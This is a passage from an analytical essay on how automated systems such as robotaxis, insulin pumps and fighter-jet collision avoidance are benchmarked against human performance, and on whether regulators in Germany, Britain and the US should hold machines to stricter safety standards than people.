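(The fixed-threshold model never braked in the remaining 4 events, none of which led to a crash.)

The fixed-threshold model drives worse than the volunteers it is meant to improve on. It crashed when the other car moved sideways quickly, because it takes the same time to respond no matter how urgent the situation is. The predictive model has the opposite fault of reacting too readily, and once braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

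Olleja and colleagues studied only cut-ins and left out drivers who had steered away instead of braking, which is a reason for caution. They also studied only volunteers who had avoided a crash, which could have given the volunteers an unfair advantage. This is a smaller concern, because only 3 of the 685 events found in the original search were crashes.

A model driver that reacts too slowly makes the test too easy, because the machine is excused from every crash the model couldn't prevent. The test becomes too hard if the model is overcautious, because crashes then count as preventable even when no real person could have prevented them.

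UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted wider rules for automated driving in June 2026, which again require the machine to match or exceed a competent human driver. The rules cover Levels 3 to 5 and exclude systems that rely on rewriting themselves as they drive, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They leave the benchmark more open than Regulation 157 did. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it defines a competent and careful driver, and would treat no approach as better than another. The two model drivers in Regulation 157 typically brake more than a second apart, so a manufacturer's choice of definition could decide whether its car passes.

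### Who chooses the scenarios

The developer usually also chooses the situations in which to compare the machine with the model driver. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo draws its situations from human crashes and near-crashes, its own test driving and its experts' judgement. Waymo requires its software to do at least as well as the model driver in each group of similar situations, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for a weakness with, say, cyclists.

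Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they happen on the road or use them to estimate a crash rate. A company's car can therefore "win" most of its tests and still crash more often than the model driver. Suppose a machine avoids a crash in nine scenarios where the model driver crashes, and crashes in a tenth where the model driver doesn't. If each of the nine comes up once in 10 million miles and the tenth comes up 20 times, the machine will have 20 crashes over that distance and the model driver will have 9.

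Scenarios based on human crashes favour the machine in another way. Human drivers had failed to prevent every crash in the Chandler study, so almost any sober replacement would have looked good. The study omits the thousands of times that people in Chandler handled something odd without trouble, as well as the errors that only machines make. Records of human crashes would not have led anyone to test whether a car drives off with a pedestrian underneath it, or speeds up between the cones of a closed freeway lane.

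Small details of a scenario can matter as much as the choice of scenario. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the results of the Regulation 157 tests depend on which measurements describe each situation, and that the size of this effect varies with the model driver and the pass mark. In a different set of tests, reported in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), an automated driver called Universe crashed in 6 of 216 runs of one kind of conflict. It avoided a collision in every run that required braking of up to 5.3 m/s², so a test limited to those runs would have given it a perfect score. In the six that required between 5.6 and 6.1 m/s², it didn't brake at all, although braking that hard was within the test's limit of 7.06 m/s².

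The simulator itself can understate danger. Some developers now use world models, AI systems that generate video of how a traffic scene might continue. Schumann and colleagues point out that recordings of human driving contain few emergencies, so a model that learns from them may not learn how emergencies unfold. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests for this by giving world models 100 scenes and having people check whether the generated video contains a collision. When it doesn't, the checkers record why, and one category is for road users who vanish from the scene.

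An independent body could reduce these biases by keeping some scenarios secret, drawing scenarios at random from both ordinary driving and crashes, and weighting them by how often they occur, but it would still be comparing the machine with a simulated person.

### Randomised trials of insulin delivery

Medicine can compare machines with real people because patients can agree to be assigned at random to a group with the machine or one without it. In a large enough trial, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including their caution and their luck, so the results in one group show roughly what would have happened to the other if the assignments had been swapped.

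Automated insulin delivery is a good example. People with diabetes who inject insulin must work out their own doses many times a day, and too much insulin can make them pass out. An automated system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and adjusts an insulin pump. Most users still do part of the job by telling the system when they eat.

*A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva et al., 2025) assigned 215 adults to an automated system and 104 to their usual method for 13 weeks. Everyone wore a glucose sensor, so the sensor alone can't explain the difference between the groups.

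| | Automated system | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months | 8.2% to 7.3% | 8.1% to 7.7% |
| Share of the day with blood sugar in the target range | 48% to 64% | 51% to 52% |

After adjusting for differences between the groups at the start, people using the machine spent 14 percentage points more time in the target range, or nearly three and a half hours more a day. The 95% confidence interval was 11 to 17 points, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

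The system in that trial mostly follows equations that engineers wrote. The "bionic pancreas" is closer to an AI controller, since it adapts its dosing to each user, who tells it only whether a meal is larger or smaller than usual. *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell et al., 2022) compared 219 people using the device with 107 who continued standard care. HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the device and stayed at 7.7% without it. Some people in the comparison group already had partly automated pumps, so the trial may understate the advantage over purely human dosing.

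Dangerous events are much harder to compare. Severe low blood sugar occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the bionic pancreas and 10.8 times with standard care. These rates come from roughly ten episodes and three, in groups of very different sizes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The type 2 trial had one such episode, in the automated group. About two-thirds of the participants were in that group, so a single episode would probably have occurred there even if automation had no effect on the risk. Both trials provide convincing evidence about daily control of blood sugar but little about the rare event that patients fear most. Waymo's record similarly provides clearer evidence about injuries than about deaths.

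The participants also inevitably knew which group they were in, and people who have just been given a new device may pay more attention to their diabetes for a few months.

A ride-hailing company such as Uber could run a similar trial by randomly assigning willing riders in Austin and Atlanta to a Waymo or a human driver. If the injury-crash rates in Waymo's own comparison held, 5 million miles with each kind of driver would produce about 19 injury crashes with humans and 3 with machines. At 5 miles a trip, each group would need a million trips. The trial would also measure the crash rate for human ride-hailing drivers, which is missing now.

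### Human reliability analysis

Engineers at nuclear plants use human reliability analysis to estimate the chance of human error, because they can't wait for enough real emergencies to measure it or create them for an experiment. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which the Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Gertman and colleagues describe it in *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (2005), and the petroleum industry has since adapted it for its own plants.

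The analyst starts with a base probability of error, which is 0.01 for working out what is wrong and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies it by eight factors:

*P* = base × time × stress × complexity × training × procedures × equipment design × fitness × work processes

A factor of 1 means that conditions are normal. Higher numbers make an error more likely and lower ones make it less likely.

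Suppose a pipe starts to leak, and the crew has to work out which part of the plant to isolate. They barely have enough time (a factor of 10), they are under high stress (2), and the written procedure is poor (5). Everything else is normal. The factors multiply to 100, so *P* is 0.01 × 100, or 1, which would mean the crew is certain to fail.

That is too pessimistic, and with one more bad factor the answer would exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more factors are worse than normal, SPAR-H therefore applies a correction, where *F* is the product of the factors:

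*P* = (base × *F*) ÷ (base × (*F* − 1) + 1)

The result here is 1 ÷ 1.99, or about 0.50. If the same crew had extra time, the time factor would be 0.1 instead of 10, the factors would multiply to 1, and the probability of error would be 0.01. In this method, giving people extra time lowers the probability of error far more than calming them down does.

The numbers are less exact than they look because they depend on analysts' judgment. For example, rating stress as "extreme" rather than "high" changes the factor from 2 to 5. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared such predictions with the performance of real crews in simulators, analysts sometimes reached quite different answers for the same task.

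The crew's 0.50 can't be compared directly with a failure rate for software that could do the same job, because the software's rate includes breakdowns when there is no leak. Suppose the software breaks down once in 10,000 hours, or 0.88 times a year. If a leak happens once in 100 years, the crew will mishandle one only 0.005 times a year, so the software seems about 175 times worse.

But a breakdown matters only if it coincides with a leak. If engineers fix each breakdown within an hour, the software is out of action for 1 hour in 10,000, so it would miss about 1 leak in 10,000. The crew would mishandle 1 in 2, so the software now seems 5,000 times better.

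Even this comparison assumes that the software always responds correctly when it is running. If its designers never considered this kind of leak, it and any identical backup may respond wrongly every time. The risk then depends on how likely the plant is to produce a situation the designers missed, which can't be inferred directly from hours of trouble-free running. Human reliability analysis has a similar gap, since it covers only the tasks that analysts thought to list, but a crew can sometimes improvise.

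A fair comparison would measure the same outcome for the crew and the software, such as the chance per year that a leak goes unisolated for 20 minutes. It would also have to include the crew's chance of catching the software's errors.

### Aircraft that take over from the pilot

Fighter aircraft are a rare case where it is fairly clear what the human would have done. Since 2014 the US Air Force has equipped F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which uses physics and a stored terrain map rather than a learned model. It compares the aircraft's position with the map and continually calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up hard. When that path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the system takes control, flies the escape and returns control to the pilot.

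The system's designers had to keep it from interfering with pilots who fly low on purpose. They ranked doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. It therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, and the pilot can still override it.

In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but he was still unconscious. The aircraft automatically pulled out of the dive, and he regained consciousness during the climb.

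Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. A manufacturer's count deserves some suspicion, but there is little doubt about what would have happened without the system. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive wasn't going to pull up, and a conscious one had already waited longer than the designers thought any attentive pilot would. Because the system waits that long to avoid interfering with the pilot, its successes are unusually easy to count. They don't show that a machine should fly the rest of the mission, because the system does only one job. It can't prevent a collision with another aircraft or a crash after an engine failure.

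Pilots have mostly accepted Auto-GCAS. Ho and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* and found that they generally trusted the system after its first year in service. Stories about the pilots it had saved probably helped. The system also requires less trust than a driverless taxi does, because a pilot who never makes a serious mistake may never feel it intervene.

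In *Comparing Trust in Auto-GCAS Between Experienced and Novice Air Force Pilots* (2017), Lyons and colleagues looked for signs of overtrust. They expected novices to trust the system more, but the two groups trusted it about equally, though the novices tended more towards complacency. A pilot who flies lower because he expects the system to save him loses some of the safety it adds, and he will be in trouble when it is switched off.

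## Whether machines should be held to a stricter standard than people

In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argues that people expect machines to be flawless but accept deaths caused by human drivers as part of travel. He says this double standard kills people by slowing the spread of safer cars. As an example, he contrasts the news coverage of Waymo cars that stalled and blocked streets during San Francisco's December 2025 blackout with the lack of coverage of the roughly 115 Americans who die in crashes with human drivers on an average day.

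### The argument for equal standards

The argument has three premises:

1. The machine causes less expected harm than the people it replaces. (Expected harm is an average in which each possible harm counts in proportion to its probability.)
2. Only expected harm matters to whether a risk is acceptable.
3. Waiting for a better machine costs more lives than it saves.

If all three are true, regulators should allow a machine as soon as it is safer than human drivers.

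Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, which is good support for the first premise. In a New York Times article that Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), Slotkin compares this to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well that continuing to give other patients a placebo would be unethical.

The third premise is less obvious, because a machine introduced later may also be better. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tested it in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) with a model of American road deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios.

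| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars improve until they are about 90% safer by 2035 than today's drivers. By the time the late cars go on sale, the early ones are just as good and have already replaced many human drivers. Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios, and waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long term in any of them.

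RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was then president of a robotics start-up and had worked on Google's driverless cars. It says neither he nor the companies influenced the research.

### Is the machine safer?

In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen point out that a crash record covers only the software in use at the time, and that companies keep changing their software. They warn that a defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it.

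How much a bad update matters depends on how much safer the fleet normally is than human drivers. Suppose a fleet drives the same distance every week, and a bad update makes it dangerous for one week a year. If the fleet has 10% fewer crashes than human drivers in the other 51 weeks, it loses its advantage for the year if its crash rate in the bad week exceeds about 6 times the human rate. If it normally has 82% fewer crashes, its crash rate in the bad week would have to exceed about 43 times the human rate.

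Even someone who cares only about expected harm has a reason to ask for more than a 10% improvement, since one bad update or one error in the estimate could erase a small advantage. Waymo's advantage is much larger, but the evidence for it comes from city streets. A defender of equal standards can reply that regulators should approve one setting at a time, much as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but still allowed it on city streets.

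The choice of human benchmark can also credit the software with safety gains that come from the car. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking. A person driving the same car would do better than the software. They call this a risk subsidy, and cite a study by Noah Goodall in which early users of one automation feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than with it off. For Waymo the subsidy seems small, because its safety advantage over human drivers shrinks only slightly when they are driving recent car models.

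A harder question is whether the benchmark should include drunk and distracted drivers. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) lists two stricter targets: matching unimpaired drivers, or causing no crashes at all. Based on the rough estimate given earlier, Waymo's cars would probably meet the first target but not the second.

### Is expected harm all that matters?

Schneier quotes an author of the book *Driving Intelligence* who thinks that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths as the road trials of driverless cars have had. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because patients die in cancer trials too, and a drug should be judged by whether more of them die with it than without it. But pedestrians, unlike patients in a drug trial or passengers in a driverless car, haven't agreed to take part.

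Human drivers don't ask pedestrians for consent either. If a machine makes crossing the road safer, as Waymo's 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes suggests, a pedestrian seems to have little reason to object. She has a much stronger objection if her own risk goes up. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* (2026), Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent passengers but triple the number of pedestrian deaths. Based on the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, about 22,600 pedestrians would die each year. If nobody else died on the roads, total deaths would still fall by about 17,400 from the current total of roughly 40,000. But people too poor to ride would bear a risk that mostly benefits people who can afford to.

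Accountability is another reason to look beyond expected harm. Slotkin himself observes that people forgive a driver partly because there is someone to forgive, whereas a machine's error looks like a bad corporate decision with no one person behind it. This is an argument for clear liability, which a lower crash rate wouldn't provide. Koopman and Widen would hold the manufacturer responsible for driving that would count as negligent in a person. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Congress has not passed a liability law for self-driving cars, so courts and states have to decide who is at fault.

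Correlated harm, in which a shared fault makes many cars crash at once, is harder to fit into the argument. Simultaneous crashes add to the expected harm because patients may die if a hospital is overwhelmed, and many people would also want to avoid such a disaster for its own sake. But a company can reduce the danger by installing each update on a few cars first, so regulators could require that instead of a lower average crash rate.

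Koopman and Widen's most serious objection concerns negligence. They imagine a driverless car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a marked crossing while its only occupant is asleep. A human driver who did this would probably be guilty of negligence, however good their record. As they put it, "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide." They conclude that a fleet that halves deaths shouldn't be excused for a negligent killing either.

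A supporter of equal standards can accept this and still want the fleet on the road. Courts punish negligent drivers without banning human driving, so a company could pay for the death while its other cars kept running. A reckless person can also lose their licence, but that penalty is hard to apply to a fleet because every car has the same driver. A person who drives 13,500 miles a year would need about 20,000 years to cover the 271 million miles in Waymo's record. Counting every offence in that time against a single licence would ban any fleet, however careful, while counting offences separately for each car would excuse a fault that thousands of cars share. It would be fairer to compare the fleet's rate of each offence per mile with the rate for human drivers, and to require the company to fix any recurring fault.

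Koopman and Widen's rule is arguably not a double standard, because the law doesn't license people according to their expected harm. An 18-year-old may drive despite belonging to a risky age group, but may not run a red light. Judging machines only by their averages would therefore treat them differently from people. The best reply is that the law judges people by their conduct partly because nobody can measure an individual's crash rate well. Where averages are available, as with vaccines, regulators do rely on them, even though a few people have serious reactions.

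### Does delay cost lives?

Kalra and Groves assume that cars improve mainly by driving a lot. They found that waiting could do as well as introducing cars early only if the cars improved quickly without widespread deployment, which they considered implausible. Their model can't test this assumption. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017) explains that the model calculates the consequences of a user's hypotheses and doesn't predict how fast cars will improve.

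Waymo's cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of what Americans drive each year. At least on city streets, a company with a small fleet can make its cars much safer than human drivers. This weakens the case for selling the public a car that is only 10% safer.

But it also makes delay more harmful once a car is as safe as Waymo's. Waymo's cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to have 58, based on the human benchmark. If each Waymo mile replaced a mile driven by a person, there would be about 20 fewer such crashes for every 100 million miles.

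Public backlash could reverse the result if introducing the cars too early turns people against the technology. Kalra told RAND that the reaction to a single crash could "grind the industry to a halt", and that the right time to introduce the cars is probably when they are somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

In RAND's two scenarios, introducing self-driving cars early saves 1.1 million lives and introducing them late saves 580,000. Suppose early introduction might provoke a permanent ban, in which case it would save no lives, while late introduction carries no such risk. Early introduction is then better unless the chance of a ban is above 47%. If the backlash only postponed the cars until 2040, early introduction would do at least as well as waiting. A permanent ban seems unlikely, given that when a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the incident ended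 Cruise's service but Waymo's kept growing.

The harm from delay also depends on what else a country does about road deaths. In *Selling AI* (2019), Bailey and Erickson argue that promoters' talk of lives saved has crowded out discussion of other solutions. Slotkin gives a good example in Helsinki, which lowered its speed limits over decades and went from July 2024 to July 2025 without a road death. A city can therefore reduce its road deaths without robotaxis. This isn't a reason to ban them, since a city could allow robotaxis and lower its speed limits too.

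Koopman adds that cheap robotaxis could increase traffic or draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are safer. He therefore prefers to count deaths per person instead of per mile.

### A machine that kills different people

Suppose human drivers in a city of a million people kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. Replacing the drivers with machines would halve total deaths but double pedestrian deaths, with 10 occupants and 40 pedestrians killed a year.

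Someone who accepts the argument for equal standards would allow the machines, because refusing them would mean 50 more deaths a year. Koopman would refuse them because, although he doesn't demand perfection, he thinks a machine should meet several separate requirements, including that it not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group of road users. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports a similar argument by the philosopher Patrick Lin, that reducing total deaths may still be unethical if it makes one group safer by putting another at greater risk.

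Who is right may depend on whether the pedestrians and the occupants are the same people. If everyone in the city walks and rides equally, each person's annual risk of death falls from 100 to 50 in a million. Everyone would then have reason to choose the machines, even though they would be in more danger on foot.

Suppose half the city only rides and the other half only walks. The riders' risk falls from 160 to 20 in a million, while the walkers' risk doubles from 40 to 80. The walkers can fairly object that they face more danger so that others can be safer, but the riders can object that a ban would leave them at 160, twice the risk the walkers are complaining about. It is not obvious that the walkers should have the veto that Koopman's requirement gives them.

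His most vivid example may make the veto look more reasonable than it is. He imagines that road deaths in the United States fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. This combines a shift in risk with lawbreaking and a fault that engineers could surely fix. Most people would want the company to fix it, whatever they thought about expected harm. The two sides disagree only when no fix is available or when it would take years.

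Airbags posed a milder version of this problem. Slotkin describes how the first ones inflated so forcefully that they killed some people in low-speed crashes, most often children and small adults. Regulators treated these deaths as a defect to correct. They let manufacturers reduce the force but left airbags in cars, so the airbags kept saving lives in the meantime.

### Feelings, reasons and rules

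The phrase "double standard" runs together three questions: what people feel about machines, what risks they should accept, and what regulators should require.

Surveys and experiments can answer the question about feelings but not the other two. Slotkin attributes much of the resistance to drivers' inflated opinion of their own skill. Even if he is right, there may still be good reasons for the resistance. Koopman sometimes treats the public's reaction as if it were justified simply because people would react that way. He predicts that a headline about robotaxis killing 10,000 schoolchildren would drown out one about 30,000 lives saved. He is probably right, but he needs a separate argument to show that the public would be correct.

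How much risk a person should accept depends on her alternatives. A careful driver may reasonably refuse a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than the average driver, while the same car would be a good choice for someone who has been drinking. Neither choice determines whether the car should be legal.

Regulators have to consider pedestrians who did not choose to share the road with self-driving cars, and they often depend on companies for their evidence. Both facts justify some requirements for machines that nobody would impose on people. Slotkin opposes the double standard, yet he wants the federal government to make every operator report its crash rate per mile and by location, which no human driver has to do. Such a rule would treat machines more strictly without keeping a safe car off the road.

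Regulators may also have to take mistaken feelings into account, because automated cars can't save lives if people refuse to use them. The consultancy DG Cities found that holding automated vehicles to a higher standard than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase British public support. But if the higher standard delays a car that is already safer than human drivers, the government is accepting some deaths now for the chance of wider use later. It should say so, and estimate how many people would die because of the delay and how many wider use would save.

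### Standards in Germany, Britain and the United States

Governments have chosen different humans as the measure, and US federal exemption rules don't use one at all.

| | Standard | Human used as the measure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's ethics commission | Less harm than human driving | Human drivers in general | Advice from 2017 |
| Great Britain | At least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and safer roads overall | Drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding | Act passed in 2024, detailed principles in draft |
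| US federal exemptions | A vehicle at least as safe overall as vehicles without an exemption | None | In force, as one of four possible grounds |

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister and chaired by a former constitutional judge, issued 20 rules, some of which come close to the argument for equal standards. Under these rules, unavoidable remaining risks don't rule out automated driving if it reduces harm overall, and introducing it may even be an ethical duty. But the commission also put the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations". It prohibited offsetting one victim against another and said that those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. These prohibitions concern how to program a car for an unavoidable crash, so they don't settle whether a city should accept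 a fleet that kills fewer people overall but more pedestrians.

British law sets the same written standard for people and automated vehicles, but applies it more strictly to the vehicles. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out that British courts already judge human driving by this benchmark. An automated vehicle has to meet it before it can drive, while many people fall short of it every day and keep their licences.

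The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the draft principles, published in June. The department considered asking for more than careful and competent driving, but concluded that nobody had defined a higher standard and that one would delay the benefits. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early British fleets will be too small to show whether they meet it. Under one of the ten principles, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which is close to Koopman's requirement. The consultation was due to close on 9 September, and Parliament should receive the final version in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), which represents insurance brokers.

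The draft's criteria mainly concern how vehicles behave, such as how well they anticipate hazards and adapt to the weather. The department assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers. During San Francisco's blackout, cars that were each behaving cautiously together blocked fire engines, which is a reason to doubt this assumption. The government will have to catch such problems through the annual monitoring that the Act also requires.

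The United States has no federal test of how well a car's software drives. Koopman and Widen explain that manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards for equipment such as mirrors and airbags, and that no regulator has to approve a car before its release. A company needs an exemption if its vehicle doesn't meet those standards, for example because it has no steering wheel. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) sets out the grounds for granting one. The ground that concerns overall safety involves a comparison with other vehicles, not with a human driver.

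NHTSA has only begun work on performance requirements for the software. In July 2026 it also announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to develop standards, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026).

For now, American regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, and they look at particular behaviour as well as crash rates. Waymo's recall and California's freeway ban, for example, followed particular errors in construction zones. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, has also told companies to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews, calling the behaviour "not acceptable" (Transport Topics, 2026). A fleet could have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still not meet that demand.
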